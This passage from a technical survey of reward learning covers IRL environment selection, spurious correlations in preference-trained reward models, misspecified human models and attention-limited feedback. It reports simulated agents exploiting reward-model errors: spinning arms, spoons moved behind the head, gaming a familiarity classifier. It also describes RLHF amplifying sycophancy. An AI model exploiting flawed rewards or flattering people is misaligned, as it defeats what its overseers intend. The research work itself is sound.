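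The bound holds when the learner first cycles through the available environments until its estimate is reliable, then collects each new demonstration in the environment that offers the most information relative to what it already has. The first term of the bound then does not depend on how many environments are available, whereas the corresponding guarantee for simply cycling through them gets worse as redundant environments are added.

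In the main experiment, the learner had 10 training environments with 20 states and 5 actions each, and received 100 demonstrations. Villin and colleagues then measured the largest loss over 1,000 unseen environments. Every pair of training environments differed substantially in the "uniform" sets, while the "arbitrary" sets also included some similar pairs.

| Method | Worst loss × 100, uniform set | Worst loss × 100, arbitrary set |
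|---|---|---|
| Learn a reward in one fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copy the expert's behaviour from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Take turns through all 10 environments | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Take turns first, then choose by information | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Choose by information from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |

All the methods used the same number of demonstrations, so the differences come from which environments the expert gave them in and how the learner used them. In the uniform sets, simply cycling through the environments achieved about 98% of the improvement from 18.18 to 2.86, so clever selection added little. Selection mattered more in the arbitrary sets, where it accounted for more than half of the improvement. A learner that cycles through an uneven set uses many of its demonstrations on environments that repeat each other.

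In the second row, the reward learned with data from one environment transferred worse than copied behaviour. This is awkward for IRL, because a common argument for learning a reward is that it should transfer better.

### Choosing the environments

The idea of letting the learner choose environments goes back at least to Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and that the agent is optimal. If the learner can also impose any dynamics, it can use a short series of environments to identify the reward to any precision, up to scale and an added constant.

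The method first pairs up the states and lets the agent in each pair either stay or move to the partner state. The agent's choice shows which state has the higher reward. One environment can test all the pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar process finds the worst. In every other state, the learner then lets the agent choose between staying and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the best or worst state. The learner adjusts the odds by repeated halving to find where each reward lies between the two extremes, much as one could by asking a person about gambles. With 100 states, about 21 environments would be enough to find every reward to within 1% of the range.

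Few experimenters can change the environment this freely, so Amin and Singh also consider a fixed set of environments. The learner picks the one that should shrink the feasible set most if the agent's response is the least helpful possible. They tested an approximate version on 10-by-10 mazes where the learner could only choose the wall positions. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. Even the best result from a single maze was off by more than 5 for at least one cell. After 25 chosen mazes, the largest error was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random selection rules. The learner saw the agent's whole policy in each maze, which is much more than a few demonstrations would show.

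Later methods drop some of these assumptions. The method in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) looks for environments where the current reward estimate should perform worst. Villin and colleagues report that it produced more transferable rewards than random choice, but without a theoretical guarantee. In their own test, where lower scores are better, it did slightly worse than taking turns on the uniform sets (3.32 against 3.15) but better on the arbitrary sets (16.52 against 19.59).

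Villin and colleagues' information-based rule succeeded most clearly on a set of 100 random mazes with three goals of unknown value. Choosing by information from the start did as well with 20 trajectories as taking turns did with 100. The rule often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal, which are useful for the same reason as the stuck door. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that none of the reachable cells is better than another. The tests covered only small environments with rewards that are linear in known features. The approach also makes sense only where changing the environment is easier than collecting another demonstration. It would suit a robotics lab that can easily swap the objects on a table for heavier ones, but not a study of driving that would require rebuilding a city.

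When the learner has no say over the environments, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, offer a different kind of guarantee. A person brings the same hidden preferences to a series of tasks, each of which also has a known reward of its own. A driver, for instance, cares about courtesy whether the task is parking or merging. The robot proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than $\varepsilon$. The tasks may never reveal the hidden reward, since they could all be identical. But then the robot can repeat what the person showed it the first time. Every mistake rules out a large share of the remaining rewards, so the total number of mistakes is at most

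$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}$$

for a reward with $d$ unknown weights, each between −1 and 1. With 10 weights and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this allows about 1,065 mistakes over the robot's lifetime, in any order of tasks. The person has to notice each of them, and the bound counts a disastrous mistake the same as one that barely exceeds $\varepsilon$.

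## Spurious correlations that survive large preference datasets

In the stuck-door example, the learned reward failed because the environment changed. A learned reward can also fail in the environment where its data was collected, because an agent trained on it may reach states that the data barely cover.

Imagine a robot that feeds a person with a spoon. Let $d$ be the spoon's signed distance from the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind the head. The true reward is $-|d|$, which is highest when the spoon is at the mouth. Suppose the reward model learns $-d$ instead. The two rewards are identical in front of the face, but behind the head the learned reward rises as the spoon moves further back, while the true reward falls.

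Now suppose that a share $p$ of the recorded positions are behind the head, over the same range of distances as those in front. The wrong reward predicts the right answer whenever both positions are in front, half the time when one is in front and one behind, and never when both are behind. Its error rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2p(1-p) + p^2 = p.$$

If 2% of the positions are behind the head, the model gets 98% of held-out comparisons right. But an agent trained on this reward will move the spoon past the mouth and behind the head, where the model gets every comparison wrong. Reinforcement learning searches for the highest predicted reward, so it tends to find states where the model's errors are large and positive.

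More data could fix the problem in this example. With 50,000 comparisons, the wrong reward would misrank about 1,000 of them, which should be enough for a flexible model to learn the true one. But no number of comparisons will help if none of the recorded positions is behind the head.

In general, the amount of data needed depends on the strength of the correlation. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features, of which only one matters to the person. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two features' differences across the compared pairs. The number of comparisons needed to estimate the weights to a given precision is roughly proportional to

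$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

A strong correlation between features increases sampling error. With $\rho = 0.99$, the learner needs about 50 times as many comparisons as with uncorrelated features, and with $\rho = 0.999$ about 500 times as many. With $\rho = 1$, the reward is ambiguous because no amount of data can separate the features.

*GIFT* (2026) points out that even a reward that is correct on the training data may assign arbitrary or misleading values to new states.

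### Three robot tasks

The spoon example simplifies a result from *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) by Tien, He and colleagues, which they describe as the first systematic study of this failure in learned rewards. They call a reward misidentified if it has low test error but produces poor behaviour when an agent optimises it.

Tien and colleagues ran their main experiments on three simulated tasks. In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward, then recorded its behaviour with between 0% and 100% of its actions replaced by random ones. They used the true reward to pick the better recording in every pair, so the preferences contained no errors.

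The three datasets contained 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons, from 40, 120 and 324 recordings. The largest dataset had 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest, but only about 8 times as many recordings. A small neural network learned the reward, and a new agent then trained on that reward for a million steps. The test comparisons came from 60 further recordings made in the same way.

| Task | Comparisons | Test accuracy | Agent's true return | Agent's success rate |
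|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 93.9% | −13.3 | 4.0% |
| | 7,140 | 96.2% | −11.9 | 5.3% |
| | 52,326 | 96.6% | −42.7 | 10.0% |
| | Trained on true reward | – | −5.6 | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | −153.0 | 5.7% |
| | 7,140 | 96.0% | −45.4 | 43.7% |
| | 52,326 | 97.6% | −27.4 | 60.3% |
| | Trained on true reward | – | 128.9 | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | −56.6 | 0.0% |
| | 7,140 | 91.8% | −68.0 | 0.3% |
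| | 52,326 | 92.8% | −47.2 | 1.3% |
| | Trained on true reward | – | 248.4 | 97.0% |

Test accuracy rose with more data in every task. In Feeding, the success rate also rose a lot, although the agent still failed about 40% of the time. In the other two tasks, the success rate never exceeded 10%. The Reacher agent's true return was much worse with the largest dataset than with the smallest.

The agents failed because they learned to maximize a reward that was wrong, not because they were poorly trained. With the largest dataset, the learned reward gave the failing agent a higher return than the successful one in all three tasks. In Reacher, the failing agent's return was 45.0 and the successful agent's was 3.4.

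The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun very fast. In the recordings, speed had a slight correlation with reward, and the network gave it a slight positive weight. Such a small error can outweigh the distance penalty at high speeds. Suppose, for illustration, that the true penalty for distance from the target is between 0 and 1, and the network wrongly adds 0.01 per unit of speed. If recorded speeds go up to 5, this error adds at most 0.05 and rarely changes which recording the network ranks higher. But an arm spinning at a speed of 200 gains 2, more than it can lose by ignoring the target. Held-out recordings don't expose the error if the arm never spins that fast in them.

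In most Feeding recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, and the network learned to reward a smaller signed distance, as in the example above. The agent moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. The Itch Scratching network made a similar mistake about distance and also rewarded the movement of two arm joints. Its agent turned the last section of the arm in circles near the itch.

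### Irrelevant, hidden and complex features

Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the action, but the reward model also received joint angles and speeds. When Tien and colleagues removed all of these irrelevant inputs, the agent performed much better. It did worse the more of them they kept. Removing the misleading input didn't help in Feeding, because that input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs.

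Missing inputs can be just as harmful. In one Feeding test, a reward model that received every relevant feature produced an agent with a 97.3% success rate. (This is far above the 60.3% in the table, probably because the test used a larger network.) When the reward model received no information about the food, the success rate fell to 4.0%. The agent still brought the spoon close to the mouth, but it spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time, even though it couldn't observe the food either. Information about the food was therefore necessary for learning the reward but not for doing the task.

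The failure on Itch Scratching was harder to fix. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since the last contact, and doesn't press too hard. The network received all the measurements needed to check these conditions, and the preference labels contained no errors. The agent still failed after Tien and colleagues added data, enlarged the network and removed the irrelevant inputs. They suspect that the network learned simpler correlations, involving a few variables, that hold throughout a trajectory.

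Performance improved sharply with the addition of one input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched successfully. But successful scratching is a term in the true reward, so this input comes close to giving the network part of what it is supposed to learn. Someone would also have to know that the feature matters before adding it.

The agents did much worse when the answers contained errors, even though test accuracy stayed high. Tien and colleagues simulated people who answered according to the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 1$, people who gave less weight to earlier rewards, people who skipped pairs of bad recordings, and people who got 10% of answers wrong at random. For the Bradley-Terry answers, about 3% of which were wrong, more comparisons seemed to reduce performance further. The theory that such answers can be more informative than perfect ones assumes unlimited comparisons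 of all possible clips.

Testing a learned reward on recorded behaviour can mislead. Measured by EPIC distance, the reward learned from noisy answers was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect answers on the states in the Feeding recordings (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the states agents visited during training (0.164 against 0.130).

### Asking about the new agent's behaviour

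When an agent goes to states that the recordings don't cover, recording it there and asking for more comparisons may not help. Tien and colleagues tested this and reported the result in an appendix. In each of 50 rounds, they took 10 trajectories from the latest agent, compared them with each other and with the original recordings, and trained the reward model and the agent a little further on the enlarged dataset. At the end, test error was still very low and the agent still performed badly.

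This result is surprising because comparisons that involve a bad new behaviour should lower its predicted reward. Tien and colleagues call the trial preliminary and don't explain the result. Each round may have changed the reward too little, or the agent may have found a new error after each correction. The method also used whatever behaviour the agent produced, without selecting the most informative comparisons. The trial is therefore weak evidence against iterative collection in general, especially since Christiano and colleagues taught their simulated robot a backflip with comparisons collected during training.

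Tien and colleagues also tried to keep the agent close to the recorded states. They trained a classifier in advance to tell recorded behaviour from the agent's, then subtracted a penalty from the reward when the agent's behaviour looked unfamiliar. Performance got even worse, apparently because the agent learned to exploit errors in the classifier as well.

### Quantity and composition

In HalfCheetah, a simulated task in which a two-legged robot learns to run, more comparisons did correct the learned reward. The true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received directly as an input. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward ranked the agent trained on it above the expert, whose true return was more than twice as high. With 7,140 comparisons, it ranked them about equally, and with 52,326 it ranked the expert far higher.

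The agent's true return rose from 1,627 to 2,968 and then fell to 1,237, compared with 3,447 for the expert. Tien and colleagues blame the final drop on the agent's training, because the learned reward was correctly higher for the expert. They expect more careful training to fix the problem, but they didn't report trying this.

McKinney and colleagues also used a version of HalfCheetah for the running task in which they found that more skilled agents supplied worse training data. Every dataset contained 2,000 comparisons. The original agent's clips covered the whole range from bad to good running when it trained for 1 million steps, but mostly showed good running when it trained for 8 million. For each amount of training, the researchers learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each.

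If the shortage of bad clips is the cause, a few hundred comparisons of bad and mediocre clips might fix it, whereas doubling the dataset with another 2,000 comparisons of good clips would not. McKinney and colleagues didn't test this directly, for example by adding bad clips back to a dataset. Even in the small grid world where fresh agents did no worse, training the original agent longer eventually moved the learned reward further from the true one, as measured by EPIC.

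Tien and colleagues' recordings ranged from random to expert behaviour, so they didn't have this particular gap. But mixing expert and random actions doesn't produce every kind of bad behaviour. For instance, it rarely produces an arm that spins at full speed, so making more recordings the same way would add few examples of that.

### When exceptions are rare but present

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six small grid tasks with misleading correlations. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves. Successful recordings end with the agent standing still at the goal, so calm water predicts success, even though the water settles wherever the agent stops. In the other three, the goal usually has a certain position or colour during training, such as a yellow key. Low-return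 recordings make up at most 10% of each dataset, to imitate real datasets in which people avoid serious failures.

With 300 to 600 comparisons, the standard method learned the real goal with some random seeds and the misleading one with others. In a task where the agent has to cross a row of lava through a gap, the average return over five runs was 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8.

Chen and colleagues' remedy, IMPEC, asks a person to rank recordings in a list. It chooses the recording whose rank should be most informative about the reward, then has the person compare it with recordings already on the list to find its place. If the new recording beats the fifth-ranked one, it must also beat everything ranked lower, so the method can infer many comparisons without asking. With 29 recordings already ranked, about five questions are enough to place a thirtieth and determine how it compares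 with all the others.

With the same total number of questions, IMPEC raised the average return in the lava task to 17.7 and reduced the standard deviation to 2.0. Its average return was higher than the standard method's in all six tasks, but the evidence is modest. The p-values were between 0.01 and 0.10 in four tasks and were 0.26 and 0.37 in the other two. In a larger test of 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and the standard method six times, a difference that chance could plausibly explain (p = 0.08).

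The standard method also worked when given enough data. It still failed in some runs with 900 comparisons, but with 1,500 it became about as consistent as IMPEC was with 300 questions. This fits the simple account of correlated features, because the datasets contained some recordings that broke the correlation, and a larger sample includes more of them. Choosing the questions well reduced the number needed to about a fifth.

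### A direct test of scale

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, studied a robot arm that has to handle the larger of two cubes. In each task, the larger cube was always the same colour in training, and the test swapped the colours. With 1,000 comparisons, a reward model for picking up the larger cube was right 98% of the time with the original colours but only 54% after the swap.

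Reward models that used camera images failed more clearly. On the task of pulling the larger cube, accuracy fell from 100% to 5.3%. Random guessing would give 50%, so the model was probably relying on colour.

Hwang and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons while training one model on two tasks, picking and placing. The larger cube was red in one task and blue in the other. Their method adds a reason to each comparison, here "the cube is larger". The table shows accuracy after the colours are swapped.

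| Comparisons per task | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking, comparisons only | 57.3% | 62.7% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| Picking, with reasons | 73.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 91.3% |
| Placing, comparisons only | 66.7% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| Placing, with reasons | 74.7% | 84.7% | 94.0% | 92.0% |

Ten times as many comparisons improved the ordinary model by 10 to 12 percentage points. In both tasks, it did worse with 2,000 comparisons than the model with reasons did with 500. Hwang and colleagues conclude that performance with ordinary comparisons quickly levels off. The results for the picking task only partly support this, since the largest dataset gave the best result.

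To use a reason, the method turns it into a vector $\psi$ with a language model, and represents each trajectory as a vector $\phi$. It then splits $\phi$ into a part that points along $\psi$ and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

Training pushes the first part to explain the person's choice and the second to contribute equally to both trajectories' rewards. If size explains the choice, this discourages the model from also using colour. When only a quarter of the 1,000 comparisons came with reasons, accuracy in picking after the swap was still 78.3%.

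The reasons supply information that the comparisons lack, much as the extra scratching input did. But a program generated the reasons, and they always identified the right feature. Real people may give vague or mistaken ones.

### Larger models and real robots

The experiments so far all took place in simulation, with answers computed from a known reward. Most of the reward models were small networks trained from scratch for one task. A large model trained on many kinds of behaviour might avoid some of these mistakes. (Language-model reward models raise the same question, with different evidence.)

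*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters on more than a million recordings from people and 21 kinds of robot. The researchers chose recordings for variety over quantity and deliberately included failures. The model learned to estimate progress during successful recordings and to predict which of two recordings was better. The researchers constructed the pairs automatically, for instance by pairing a success with a failure or a normal video with a partly reversed one, so no person had to judge them.

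A controlled test in simulation measured how well the learned rewards ranked successes above failures in new tasks, on a scale from −1 to 1. A model trained only to estimate progress in 1,709 successful recordings scored 0.63. Adding comparisons built from the same recordings raised the score to 0.74, and adding 1,929 failed recordings raised it to 0.92. The failed recordings also doubled the size of the dataset, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of including failures from the effect of having more data.

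The better rewards also led to better behaviour. On one real-robot task, training with the full model's rewards raised the success rate from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for an earlier reward model. *RoboReward* (2026), which introduced that earlier model, also reports that more accurate rewards led to better policies, in simulation and on real robots.

These results are consistent with those of Tien and colleagues, whose test recordings came from the same process as the training data. Accuracy is probably a better guide when the test includes new scenes and real failures. In one set of simulated tasks, Hwang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between reward accuracy under changed conditions and the success of the resulting policies.

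A model can learn to predict comparisons accurately without improving the part that supplies the reward. In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to estimate progress, then added comparisons between successful and failed recordings. On four simulated tasks, the model predicted 98.3% of held-out comparisons correctly. But agents trained with its progress estimates had an average success rate of 19.4% during training, compared with 19.6% without the comparisons.

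One part of the model predicted the comparisons, while another estimated the progress that the agents received as a reward. The comparisons also showed only which recording was better overall, not when things went wrong. When Nie and colleagues trained on labels for particular events instead, using the same additional recordings, the average success rate rose to 36.7%. If a robot drops a cup, for example, the label shows that progress is lower after the drop than before.

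In this experiment, the agents also received the true reward for completing the task. The progress estimates served only as potential-based shaping, so poor estimates could slow learning but couldn't make the wrong behaviour optimal, unlike the learned rewards in Reacher and Feeding.

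## When the model of the human is wrong

Suppose a person plans only four steps ahead. A reward worth 1 lies three steps away, and a reward worth 10 lies eight steps away in the opposite direction. The person walks to the small reward every time, because the large one is outside their planning range. A learner that assumes an optimal planner with a discount factor of 0.9 concludes that the far reward is worth at most 1/0.9⁵ ≈ 1.69. A thousand more demonstrations from the same starting point would lead to the same wrong conclusion.

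This is worse than ambiguity, because the demonstrations eliminate the true reward instead of leaving it in the feasible set alongside wrong ones.

*Human irrationality* (2021) gives a similar example of a short-sighted person. In its simulations, irrationality sometimes hindered and sometimes helped a learner that accounted for it. Wrongly assuming that the person was Boltzmann-rational did far more damage than the irrationality itself.

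### What the fit converges to

Let $q$ be the distribution of answers that people really give to a question, and $p_R$ the distribution that the assumed model predicts under reward $R$. With unlimited data, the average loss that maximum likelihood minimises is

$$-\mathbb{E}_q[\log p_R] = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_R).$$

The entropy $H(q)$ doesn't depend on the reward, so the fit converges to the reward whose predicted answers have the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the real ones, as a Bayesian learner's beliefs do. This divergence is averaged over the questions in the dataset, so when the model is wrong, the learned reward can depend on how often each question appears.

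### Which mistakes do little harm

Some wrong models still lead to the right behaviour. Suppose a person has two actions in every state and takes the better one 80% of the time, however much better it is. A Boltzmann learner with $\beta = 1$ infers a gap in value between the actions of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in every state. The sizes of the gaps are wrong, but the learner still identifies the better action in every state, so a robot trained on this reward does well in the same environment. The same holds for anyone who, unlike the short-sighted walker, takes the best action more often than any other in every state, as long as the learned reward is flexible enough to reproduce the frequencies.

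A mistake in the model of the human can also be harmless in one environment but harmful in another. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.8 and $\beta = 1$ chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 in five steps. The later reward is worth 0.66 to them now, so they usually take the immediate one. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9, and is given the immediate reward of 1, infers that the later reward is 1.11 instead of 2. It still predicts this choice correctly. But if the wait shrinks to two steps, the later reward is worth 1.28 to the person, while the learner calculates 0.90 and wrongly chooses the immediate reward.

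Skalse and Abate derive necessary and sufficient conditions for how far a demonstrator can depart from the optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy models before the learner draws faulty conclusions. They treat transfer to new environments separately. They also argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of error, so the important question is whether a mostly accurate model gives a mostly accurate reward.

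Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the learned reward. For any task with continuous actions, any dataset and any assumed model, they construct a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model and whose most likely actions are exactly the recorded ones. The squared error in the learned reward parameters is still more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the recorded actions, which is a very unnatural kind of bias.

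The more hopeful answer assumes that the log-likelihood of each action curves downwards by at least a fixed amount $c$ as the reward parameters change. The expected squared error is then at most

$$\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the person's real policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one. The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in this bound, but a better model of the person lowers it. Cutting the divergence to a quarter halves the guaranteed distance from the true parameters. Hong and colleagues found no large errors from small mismatches in grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, including with real human demonstrations. They also give a simple navigation problem that violates the assumption.

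Zolnouri's bound for preferences under an inexact dynamics model has a similar floor, which more comparisons can't lower. With a suitable amount of regularisation, the floor is of the order of the square root of the error in the learner's beliefs about the state.

Mistakes about the options a person had can be much more serious. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who had no way to judge the cheaper of two products on its merits. A robot that doesn't account for this infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging. Some of these errors have mild effects, but in the most extreme case, the person's feedback looks like the worst possible choice under the true reward, so the robot's estimate moves strongly towards the opposite reward.

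### Learning the biases from the same behaviour

If no fixed model of the person is right, the learner could try to infer the person's biases along with the reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the learner can't separate the two from behaviour alone.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person as a pair $(p, R)$. The planner $p$ is a rule that turns any reward into a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The learner knows the policy $p(R)$ exactly and must infer $R$ from it. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. One example is the planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

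Consider the expert who goes to room B and stays there. Perhaps they like B and plan well. Perhaps they dislike B and systematically choose the worst action for their own goals. Or they may want nothing at all and just behave this way. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$, from which it follows that

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R).$$

The expert who plans well and the one who plans perversely therefore behave identically in every possible house. Demonstrations from a second environment separated the true two-room reward from the shaped one, but they cannot distinguish these two experts.

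A robot that knows nothing about the planner can't guarantee low regret either. Whatever policy it follows, some reward makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. With two actions worth between −1 and 1, a robot that always picks the same action could have a regret of 2. Choosing by coin toss reduces the worst-case expected regret to 1, the lowest possible.

The usual response to such results is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Any planner and reward that together fit the behaviour also generate it, so the program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. But two degenerate explanations need little more than that program. One is that the person simply follows this policy. The other combines a reward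 of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else with a planner that looks one step ahead. Both are therefore close to the simplest possible, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly.

They also conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is longer. It would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay, and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even for one person over time.

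This conjecture is the weakest step. If brains compute behaviour from goals, the shortest program for the behaviour might contain the true planner and reward, which would then be about as simple as the degenerate pairs. The same argument may also wrongly count against simplicity in physics. One could split physics into laws and initial conditions in equally degenerate ways, yet physicists seem to do well by preferring simple theories. But neither objection affects the reversed pair. Two minus signs add almost nothing to a program, so $(-p, -R)$ is about as simple as $(p, R)$ whatever the shortest program is.

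Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they fall short of it, and that it can't derive these from observation. The assumptions can be fairly weak. Assuming that people get what they want more often than chance would rule out the perverse planner. One could also assume good planning only where planning is easy. If the short-sighted walker stands one step from both rewards and takes the one worth 10, the learner can conclude that this reward is larger. It can then attribute the walker's choice in the eight-step case to a limited planning range, as long as the walker wants the same things in both cases.

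Another approach is to learn the biases in tasks where the reward is known. An experimenter could pay the walker to collect tokens and discover that the walker ignores any token more than four steps away. Under the corrected model, the original demonstrations would no longer limit the value of the far reward, so the learner would be uncertain about that value instead of wrong. This approach assumes that the payment captures what the person wants during the experiment and that their biases carry over to other tasks. Hong and colleagues report that when Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn general biases from demonstrations in similar tasks, they found it difficult without prior knowledge.

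### Judging decisions instead of rewards

Knox and colleagues used a task with a known reward to test models of how people compare clips. They taught people a grid game in which a delivery van earns $50 at its destination, loses $50 if it hits a sheep, and pays a small cost for most moves. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

The standard model assumes that people add up the reward within each clip. The alternative assumes that they judge how far the clip falls short of the best possible play. When moves have certain outcomes, this shortfall is

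$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_{\sigma} r + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best return available from state $s$. Suppose each move costs 1 and the van starts five moves from its destination. Two moves in the right direction have a total reward of −2 and a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two moves in the wrong direction also have a total reward of −2, but a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The standard model predicts an even split, whereas the regret model predicts that 98% of people prefer the clip in which the van gets closer.

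The regret model predicted held-out human answers better than the standard model, but neither predicted individual answers well. The regret model's prediction loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the standard model and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the answer the person gave.

More data did help the less accurate, standard model. With fewer than about 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model usually kept a small lead. But Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help the standard model. Without it, that model's policies were worse than moving at random. In 100 simulated worlds where each model learned from answers it had generated itself, the regret model did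 better at every dataset size, so some of its advantage has nothing to do with human psychology.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why the wrong model can work. If people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed reward, the learned reward converges to the optimal advantage $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, the return from an action minus the return from the best one. In the two rooms, the advantage is 0 for going from A to B or staying in B, and −0.9 for the other two actions. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards can get at most 0, and it gets 0 only by acting optimally.

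The result is a shaped reward, so it can fail in new environments as other shaped rewards do. If the two controls in room A are swapped in another house, the robot presses "go" forever, collects a learned reward of 0 and never reaches B. Estimation errors can also cause failures in the original environment. In a task without discounting, an agent may circle a loop forever if the estimated advantages around it add up to slightly more than 0.

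### When attention varies between comparisons

People can also judge the right quantity and still miss the evidence. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of preferring one item to another as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that the person would see after careful thought, and $\beta$ is an attention multiplier specific to that comparison. The default $\eta$ covers influences such as order or format. An even split between two answers can mean that they are equally good, or that one contains a serious error that few people notice. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

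If $\beta$ is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, limited attention only rescales the reward. If $\beta$ varies, there may be no reward that fits. Xing proves that a set of rewards can reproduce the log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. The table shows one version of his three-item example, in which the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0.

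| Pair | True gap | Attention $\beta$ | Log-odds | Better item wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B against C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

In every pair, the majority prefers the better option. But the first and last rows imply that A should beat C with log-odds of 2.4, and the actual log-odds are 0.4. A Bradley-Terry model cannot fit all the rows exactly. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, its fitted rewards converge to 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so it ranks B above A.

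For faint preferences, the compromise is a least-squares fit. If the log-odds are $\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon$ and $5\varepsilon$ in the order of the table, the learner minimises

$$(r_A - r_B - \varepsilon)^2 + (r_A - \varepsilon)^2 + (r_B - 5\varepsilon)^2,$$

with C fixed at 0. The solution is $\tfrac{8}{3}\varepsilon$ for A and $\tfrac{10}{3}\varepsilon$ for B. People pay close attention when they compare B with C, which inflates B's reward, and little attention when they compare A with C, which holds A's down.

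As in the example of the cleaning robot's inattentive judge, more data only makes the learner more confident in its mistake. After 10,000 comparisons of each pair in the table, it wrongly places B above A by seven standard errors.

Extra comparisons can create the mistake. If nobody had compared A with C, the other two pairs would give 2.4 for A and 2 for B, which is the right order. Adding comparisons of A with C reverses the order, even though the majority is right about that pair too. In the faint-preference version, the reversal happens once there are more than a third as many comparisons of A with C as of each other pair. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a related case with four responses, in which people's choices lean towards one group of responses but the best Bradley-Terry fit gives that group a lower average reward.

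Counting majorities would rank A, B and C correctly, but only because the example has no defaults. Suppose a correct answer is better than a wrong one by 1, attention is 0.5, and a confident tone gives the wrong answer a default advantage of 1. The log-odds of choosing the correct answer are then 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the human chooses the wrong answer 62% of the time. If confident answers have the same advantage in every comparison and attention is constant, the log-odds around every cycle sum to zero. The Bradley-Terry model then fits perfectly, even though its reward includes a bonus for sounding confident.

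Xing shows that a more flexible model can't repair this from the same answers. For any rewards $v_i$ and any attention levels, the defaults

$$\eta_{ij} = \ell_{ij} - \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j)$$

reproduce the observed log-odds exactly. Even without defaults, any rewards in the same order as the majorities fit for some choice of attention levels.

Low attention is expensive even when the learner knows its level and there are no defaults. To tell whether the true gap is $+\delta$ or $-\delta$ with an error probability of at most $\alpha$, any method needs at least

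$$n \ge \frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2\delta^2}$$

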